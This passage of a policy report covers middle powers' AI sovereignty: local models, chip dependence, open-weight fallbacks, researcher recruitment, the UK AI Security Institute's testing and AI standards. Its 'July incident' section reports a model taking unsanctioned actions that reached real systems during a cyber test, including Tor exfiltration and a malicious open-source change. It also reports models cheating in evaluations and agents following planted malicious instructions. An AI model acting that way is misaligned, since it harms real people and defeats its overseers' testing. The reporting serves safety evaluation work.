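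The canton of Ticino uses the Swiss AI model Apertus to translate government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Its migration office benefits most, since it handles personal papers in many languages. About 40% of the model's training data is in languages other than English, compared with roughly 10% for typical models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads. The number of outside deployments is a better measure of use, and the project's community manager knows of only about 70.

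Apertus is well behind on harder work. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model and likes it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency, has not used Apertus in client projects because its answers stray too often from the documents it is given. The developers use only public data and respect copyright, which makes the model somewhat worse. A second version is due in 2027.

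Apertus therefore meets the aim of running services domestically for a few tasks, above all translation. If the US government cut off access to American models again, Ticino's migration office could carry on as usual, but Apertus would be little help to a Swiss bank that relied on an American model to write and check software.

### What remains foreign

All six programmes depend heavily on Nvidia, whose chips come from Taiwan and remain subject to American export law. The gigafactories will probably deepen Europe's dependence. The European Commission followed up the EU–US trade deal by signing letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the sites (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform). In that 2025 deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

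South Korea has the best chance of replacing some American chips with its own. Upstage earned praise in the competition for running its model on chips from FuriosaAI, a South Korean start-up. But Kan and colleagues consider FuriosaAI and its domestic rival Rebellions well behind Nvidia and AMD in software and chips deployed. TSMC also makes FuriosaAI's main chip, so American law could still apply to it.

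Foreign companies run some of the data centres too. Cohere's subsidised computing in Ontario comes from CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Washington can order an American operator to switch off a service, and US law lets courts demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. Isambard-AI and Alps are better protected because public institutions run them, although the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built both. The French company Eviden built JUPITER.

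| Interruption | What would keep working | What would stop or decline |
|---|---|---|
| Washington cuts off American models | Apertus in Ticino, the South Korean models, research on Isambard-AI | Services that companies in all these countries buy from OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Washington stops new chip sales | Every machine already installed | The gigafactories, South Korea's 10,000 new chips, the UAE's expansion |
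| Nvidia stops software updates and spare parts | The same machines, for a time | All of them, as faults and security holes build up |
| A foreign operator withdraws | Isambard-AI, Alps, JUPITER | The Abu Dhabi campus and Cohere's Ontario site, until someone else takes over |
| Chinese developers stop publishing their models | Copies already downloaded | The supply of better ones |

These programmes would cope well with a repeat of the June 2026 cut-off, provided users had already moved to a local model. A long chip embargo would be much harder to withstand. None of the six has a full substitute for American chips, so a country could run its existing machines for several years but would fall further behind each year. However, an embargo on allies is much less likely than another order about models, and it would also cost Nvidia a great deal.

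### Open-weight models as a fallback

Most countries can get a model they can keep by downloading an open-weight one instead of training their own. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a ministry could run its own copy on one machine. A national service with millions of users would need many more servers, which is the best argument for spending public money on chips.

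How far behind the open models are depends on the measure:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Gap to the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days |
| The same index, best American open model | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average from January 2026 | The leading open model at each point | Four months |
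| Epoch's index of cyber abilities | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | Six to seven months |
| US government evaluation, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (China) | About eight months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the gap, counting back to the first day a closed model matched the open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so the laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private. Epoch AI found the four-month average in the first part of 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest estimate, from the American agency CAISI.

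Single scores can mislead. On its release in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). American companies had released better models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

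A lag of three or four months matters little for office work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. Both can do jobs that would take a person under eight hours. The lag matters more in cybersecurity, where open models are six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic expected rivals to need about that long to match Mythos, so a country that relied on open models could get similar tools at about the same time as its attackers.

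British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models in July and found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits or plan attacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). A hospital's security team might welcome a model that does not refuse its requests, but criminals can download the same model.

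### Security and dependence on China

Running a Chinese model on domestic machines means no data has to go back to the developer. UK AISI lists this among the main benefits of open models, along with the freedom to adapt them. But any weaknesses in the model remain. A 2025 evaluation by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, criticised DeepSeek's models for poor security and censorship. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow planted malicious instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims than American models did.

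American officials had an interest in that result. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later he cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, which gave other governments reason to apply his warning to the United States. The weaknesses are real, but a careful user can reduce some of them. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove its censorship, and a company can limit which systems an agent can access. Hidden behaviour is harder to address, because nobody can yet reliably find it by inspecting a model's parameters. An open data set like Apertus's helps, but Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its data.

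A developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones or tighten its terms. Moonshot already requires businesses that earn more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3. Kan and colleagues imagine a company in 2028 that must keep its data in-house and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody publishes better ones. A government that switched to Chinese models would no longer face the risk of a sudden American order, but it would risk gradually falling behind.

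It could reduce the second risk by using Ergo, which would add about three more months of lag, or by keeping several models ready. Both protections would weaken in what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call "Chokepoint World", in which American laboratories improve quickly and stop others from training on their models' answers. Open models would then fall further behind, and the United States would have more reason to restrict its own.

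### Where researchers train and work

Instead of buying chips, a country can recruit people who know how to use them. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Of the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States and 8% in Britain. The figures are old, but no middle power has since built a laboratory that would change them much.

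Middle powers often train people who then leave. Ilya Sutskever earned his doctorate in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and later co-founded OpenAI in California. Canada has funded more than 120 AI research chairs since 2017 to keep such people. Hinton stayed in Toronto but worked part-time for Google, so much of the commercial benefit of his work went to an American company.

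Recruitment schemes grew after the Trump administration cut research funding in 2025. The money and results vary widely:

| Scheme | Money | Goal or result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Global Impact+ initiative | Up to C$1.7 billion over more than a decade | More than 1,000 researchers |
| UK Global Talent Fund | £54 million | 60 to 80 researchers |
| Choose Europe for Science | €500 million for 2025–27 | Larger grants for researchers who move to Europe |
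| Aix-Marseille University's Safe Place for Science | €15 million | About 300 applicants for about 20 places |
| South Korea's AI competition | About $1.4 million per company | One of five companies took the offer |

Apart from South Korea's, these programmes cover science in general, so their totals are a poor guide to AI. The French scheme attracted far more interest than it had places. In AI the problem is pay, because the best researchers can earn far more than any university offers. Britain's fund works out at roughly £770,000 per researcher, including research costs, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. South Korea offered companies public money to hire abroad, but only Upstage took it.

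A middle power has a better chance of attracting younger researchers, especially if they cannot get an American visa. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The fee was initially for a year and applied to workers outside the country. Laboratories that pay researchers millions of dollars can easily afford it, but it can stop a university or start-up from hiring someone. The government also changed the H-1B lottery in 2026 to favour higher-paid workers, which helps the big laboratories. People already studying in the United States could generally switch visas without paying the fee, so American universities kept much of their appeal to foreign students.

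Stanford's 2026 AI index found that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. The fall began well before the visa changes, so those changes cannot explain all of it, and researchers who stay away do not necessarily go to a middle power. Some evidence suggests they would go to Canada. In July 2023 it offered work permits to H-1B holders in the United States, who filled all 10,000 places within two days. The offer was open to skilled workers in general, so it is unclear how many worked in AI.

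Visa offers and grants do little unless researchers have enough chips when they arrive. Motif, for example, has a strong model but may leave South Korea because it lacks enough computing power.

Talent is also harder to bargain with than chip equipment. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but it cannot stop an engineer from moving to California, and few democracies would want to. A country with many good researchers can build its own models, test foreign ones and write informed rules, but it cannot credibly threaten to withhold those researchers.

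### Offices of American laboratories

Many governments welcome offices of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to keep researchers at home and gain some influence over the companies, but there is little evidence that they gain influence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory later tried for years to win more independence from Google, without success. DeepMind's London headquarters gave the British government good contacts and a large pool of experts, but no say in what DeepMind released.

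A foreign AI company can also close its local office. DeepMind opened its first foreign office in Edmonton in 2017, attracted by a university group that Canadian public money had helped to build, and closed it in January 2023 when its parent company was cutting jobs. When Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict access in June 2026, countries that hosted the company's offices, including the UK and Japan, were not exempt, and the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

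A government's power over its market has worked better. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI, which had no office in Italy, from processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. Within a month OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check and restored the service.

Foreign AI companies' local offices spread skills in the host country. Three Frenchmen founded Mistral, now Europe's best-known AI developer, in Paris in 2023. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked at Meta's research laboratory in the city, and Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind's Paris office. France gained a company whose models its government and armed forces can use, though it had no say in how Meta built its models.

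## Safety institutes and access for testing

A government that employs good AI researchers can have them test other countries' models as well as build its own. Outside the United States, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most testing. Developers usually give the institute a model before release, and it tests the model and reports its findings. The developer may then change the model, its safeguards or the terms on which people can use it. Britain can affect American AI this way without holding a chokepoint. But the developer can refuse to hand over the model or ignore the findings, and in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back.

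### Staff, money and legal basis

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, after hosting the first international AI safety summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, part of the science ministry, had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco, near the main American laboratories. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and that year's government spending review set aside £240 million for it. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

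No British law entitles the institute to access a model. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but access still depends on voluntary agreements with companies. These include a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act.

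Developers have several reasons to cooperate. The institute's testing is free, and because it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its testers know more about real attackers than most companies do. A good result from a government body also convinces customers more than the company's own tests do, and a company that cooperates gives politicians less reason to legislate. But these incentives are mild. In Drezner's terms, Britain has little to threaten with, because a developer that shut the institute out would lose only free advice and some credibility.

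The kind of access matters as well as the timing. As a "trusted testing partner", UK AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure what a model could do if someone got past them. A government with an ordinary customer account would mostly learn how good the filters are. In July 2026 the institute also published early lessons from testing the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. A company has to trust an outsider a good deal to allow such testing.

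### What developers changed

The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Developers are known to have changed something afterwards in only a few cases, and the evidence that the tests caused the change varies in strength.

| Case | When the institute tested | What the developer did | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and OpenAI's o1, late 2024 | Before release, with the US institute | Released both | No change publicly tied to the tests |
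| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, 2025 | During development and after release | Fixed flaws and retrained filters | OpenAI credited the testers |
| Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | During development and after release | Restructured them | Anthropic credited the testers |
| Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | After release to vetted users | Raised its own risk rating | Anthropic cited incidents in cyber tests |
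| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Before release | Launched with tighter cyber safeguards | OpenAI described only the order of events |

The clearest cases date from September 2025, when the institute and the two companies described their work together. OpenAI said British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had rebuilt part of its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Both companies wanted to look cooperative and chose which stories to tell, but they gave specific accounts of what went wrong.

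In these cases the companies changed their safeguards, but none is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of the institute's findings. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it announced the restriction before the institute published its evaluation, so the company may well have decided alone.

### What the cyber tests found

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably finish was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and models released that spring exceeded the new trend too.

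In one of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, a model attacks the simulated network of a small company with poor defences. No model had finished it until Mythos Preview did so in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations, which suggested that the gains were not limited to one developer (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

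The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, and expected it to last. The network simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, contains no deliberately planted way in, and took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

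For this test, the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, so the result does not mean that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The institute still considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models probably have abilities that this test did not measure. I find the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol most informative, since all three models faced the same simulated network and only the two newer ones got in.

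The testers had an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. That left very little time to test the model, report on it and have the developer respond. Twelve runs of median length would take more than a week back to back, so the institute must have done several at once. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader help with cybersecurity. It may already have planned some of this, because it had given the model "Critical", the highest cyber rating under its own rules. The institute's results support that rating and would make it awkward for OpenAI to lower it later.

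Early access also helps Britain even if the developer changes nothing. The NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. The public report came out two weeks after the launch, but British officials could have known its main result before customers had the model. Countries that rely on the institute's publications get the same information later.

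### The July incident

Testing can also do damage. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Mythos 5, which was supposed to attack a simulated network, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. The institute stopped the related tests and published a report on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

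Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but it no longer is. On 1 October the institute published an account of further security changes and the work that remained. Any middle power that sets up its own institute will need similar protections, which a university laboratory with a few researchers may struggle to provide.

The incident also produced useful information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations, which very probably included the British report. The institute then tested for the same behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier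 OpenAI models. It published that result on 28 September, while its access to new American models was in doubt.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, as cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). METR, an American evaluation group, did test the model. The institute could presumably still use the more restricted public version, Fable 5.1.

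On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, the aim was to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

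It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) both say that it did, but Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House had asked privately by the end of August, or Anthropic held the model back because it already knew the government's policy. Anthropic's announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners fits both explanations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts a second refusal by Anthropic within the month, though the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

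The White House made a request and is not known to have issued an order. Politico reported that the companies did not object. Anthropic had been subject to an export order in June and had good reason not to risk another, so the administration may not have needed to make any threats. Anthropic declined to comment, so this is an inference from the timing.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give the institute models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that neither the White House nor the companies immediately replied to Reuters. The best confirmation came in November. The institute tested the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 had a section on the institute's testing, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and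 Mythos 5.2* (2026) show. An American agency may still have tested both models first.

### Why Washington changed course

The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. No offer or formal argument from London is public. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story broke, but there is no public evidence that they discussed the institute.

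The British government's public statements are unlikely to have persuaded the White House. Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, and Narayan planned a speech on 12 October arguing that the leading laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Narayan's planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches but would not give the institute a right to test anything.

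Lobbying is the only explanation with direct reporting behind it, though the report may have come from British officials who wanted to credit their minister. There are other plausible explanations:

- American agencies may simply have finished testing the models in question. The official had described a rule about who goes first, and such a rule lapses for each model once the Americans are done. In that case Britain would face the same delay with every new model.
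- The administration may have become more willing to accept outside checks in general. Two days before The Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.
- The institute's security changes of 1 October may have reassured Washington. However, the stated reason for the request was to protect American systems, and no official publicly mentioned the July incident.

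Whatever the reason, Washington gave up little by changing its mind. The institute's tests are useful to American companies, and its results had supported American warnings about cyber risks. London would have struggled to make a credible threat, because Britain wanted access to the models more than the developers needed the tests. The outcome is a modest success for expertise and diplomacy, and it came from asking for something that was easy to grant.

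Britain's institute may get only a few days to test a model, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, if American agencies use most of the 30 days that the June order allows them and the developer keeps its launch date. Britain has no published guarantee against this.

### Institutes in other middle powers

Several other countries set up institutes in 2024 and 2025, most of them much smaller. The figures below date from those years, and some institutes have probably grown since. The figures are hard to compare because some governments count staff and others count grants.

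| Country | Started | Form | Size or money | Best-known published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a state agency for information technology | A few dozen staff | Guides to evaluating models and looking for flaws in them |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Based at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre that hosts it | Joint tests in many languages and of AI agents |
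| Canada | November 2024 | Government institute that funds outside research | C$50 million over five years | Research grants |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned | Safety evaluation of a Korean company's language model |
| France | January 2025 | Links four existing public bodies | No separate legal entity | Work by the four bodies, including Inria |
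| India | January 2025 | Hub with university partners | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Projects on subjects such as deepfakes and bias |

In safety reports published up to the end of 2025, American developers generally named only the British and American institutes as government bodies that had tested their models before release. Among other countries, Japan has made the most promising start. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, when the company opened its Tokyo office, although a memorandum of this kind does not guarantee early access to models. The Japanese government has also said that it wants to expand the institute towards the size of the British one.

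Unlike Britain, South Korea has given its institute a legal basis, through the AI Basic Act. The act can protect the institute from a change of government in Seoul, but it does not require an American company to hand over an unreleased model. The most natural models for the institute to test are Korean ones, such as those in the national competition.

The French and Indian safety institutes are cheaper than new ones would be because they use existing laboratories. France's includes the national cybersecurity agency and the state testing laboratory, which have experience with sensitive systems. Coordination is probably the weakness of this approach, since a developer with two weeks for testing before a launch would rather deal with a single team that already has clearances, computers and a contract.

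An institute without early access can still download open-weight models on the day of release and test them without permission. It can also use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI has offered for free since April 2024. In UK AISI's July 2026 tests, leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, so an institute in Seoul or Ottawa could learn roughly what the closed models can do by testing open ones, but only after that delay.

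The other institutes may also know things that the British one does not. A test in English can miss failures in Korean or Hindi, and American companies have fewer people who can check for them. Singapore has specialised in multilingual testing, which may give a small institute more influence than copying Britain's cyber tests would.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India was not among them. The network has no power over companies, and its main practical work has been joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same models and compare their methods.

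The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot evaluation on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation could change the results. Such differences can let a developer dismiss a bad score if another government's test gives a better one.

Singapore led a larger exercise that tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes concluded that people still had to check the automated systems that graded the answers. In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by using software. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. The testers focused on measuring agents reliably and did not try to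 rank the models.

These tests used models that companies had already released, so members got no early access. The tests are valuable for their common method, which smaller institutes could not easily develop alone. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul to continue work on best practice. By then the British institute had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, a problem any common method will have to address.

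The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety". The Trump administration had already dropped the word in June 2025, when it renamed the American member, the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and competitiveness. Canada's institute is also abbreviated CAISI.

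The United States was the network's first chair but now works mainly with Britain. An April 2024 agreement between their institutes provides for joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models, and the institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But the June order made the security agencies responsible for testing American models for cyber abilities. The September request came from a White House office rather than CAISI, so good relations between the institutes could not protect Britain's access.

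Britain has since made closer arrangements with other middle powers. In May 2026 its institute agreed with Australia's to work on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. The published summaries contain no promise of access to unreleased models, which Britain could hardly offer because developers own them.

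## Technical standards, regulation and summits

Most countries have no institute that American laboratories will trust with an unreleased model, but they can try to write the rules that those laboratories follow. They can help draft technical standards, require companies to comply with a law in order to sell in their market, or collect voluntary promises at summits. Each route can be judged by whether it changed what a frontier developer did. The evidence is rarely conclusive, since nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise.

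### Writing an international standard

ISO and the IEC, two organisations in Geneva, publish many of the world's technical standards. Their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Japan's JISC, and they send experts from companies, universities and government.

A member proposes a subject, and the members vote on whether to open a project. A working group then writes a draft, collects comments from the national bodies and revises the text, sometimes several times. The late draft passes its ballot if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote. At its May 2026 meeting, the parent committee listed 25 participating countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), so the United States and China together had two of its 25 votes.

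According to ISO, an American, Wael Diab, chairs SC 42 until the end of 2027, and the American standards body runs its secretariat. Middle powers hold most of the lower posts. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the conveners who run the working groups, including those shared with other committees. Of the ten that SC 42 supplied, two came from Japan and one each from Britain, Canada, France, Ireland, Italy, Switzerland, the United States and China. None of the editors the committee reappointed for eleven documents in October 2020 was American.

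Convener and editor posts give a country less influence than their number suggests. Conveners must be neutral, and many of the experts work for large technology companies, so a British or German editor may work for an American company. But the posts cost little to hold. Luxembourg has 28 national delegates following the international and European committees on AI, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a government data sheet.

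### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation has to write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess risks and effects on the people concerned, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify the system, and a 2025 companion standard covers the auditors.

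The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company could release a dangerous model and keep its certificate as long as it followed its own procedures.

Other countries have copied the standard instead of writing their own. India's July 2024 version is identical to the original, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). European standards bodies also adopted it, and Slovenia published its edition in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026).

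Amazon's cloud division obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, though no law required it. They probably wanted the certificates because business customers often ask for them. The companies had to document their procedures and submit to regular audits, which they might not have done otherwise. But Anthropic already had the main policies that the auditors examined, and neither company is publicly known to have changed a model to get its certificate.

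Later standards may matter more. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 others, including a series on testing AI and a common format for reporting incidents. A regulator that wanted comparable reports from several developers could adopt such a format. But the American and Chinese delegations would have to agree to the format first. Participants in a July dialogue on AI governance thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents.

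### Europe's late standards

European standards are a stronger tool because they can have legal force. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or policing, into instructions engineers can follow. Their joint committee, JTC 21, draws on more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, is German, and its vice chair in 2024 was French.

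JTC 21's working groups write the drafts, and national bodies normally have twelve weeks to vote and comment on them in the Enquiry stage. The revised text then goes to a Formal Vote. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must assume that the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not.

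Countries outside the EU can take part in CEN and CENELEC because neither is an EU body. Britain's standards organisation is a member and published the first AI Act standard as a British standard in July 2026, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). British experts can therefore help write technical rules for the EU market, although Britain no longer votes on EU law.

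The European standards for the EU AI Act are late. In *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, Hilding and Fischer (2024) of Danish Standards expected them in early 2025. The target moved to August 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, and then to the last quarter of 2026. The first standard, on quality management, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

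| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Gives a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Entered the Enquiry in May 2026, over eight months late |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft in July 2026 |
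| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets | Draft in July 2026 |

The dates for cybersecurity and risk management come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Adam Leon Smith, a British editor of several of the international standards, blames the delay partly on the committee's size and diversity. He adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas that had no established practice to write down.

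CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the European standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and any draft that did well in the Enquiry would skip the Formal Vote. Comments from the Enquiry would then wait for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

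Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. In April 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission's president about the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She considered this significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. In November she asked the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

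The delay has probably affected companies more than the finished standard has, because it strengthened the case for postponing the law. The standards also cover high-risk uses, while the AI Act regulates frontier models separately, under a code of practice.

### What the EU postponed

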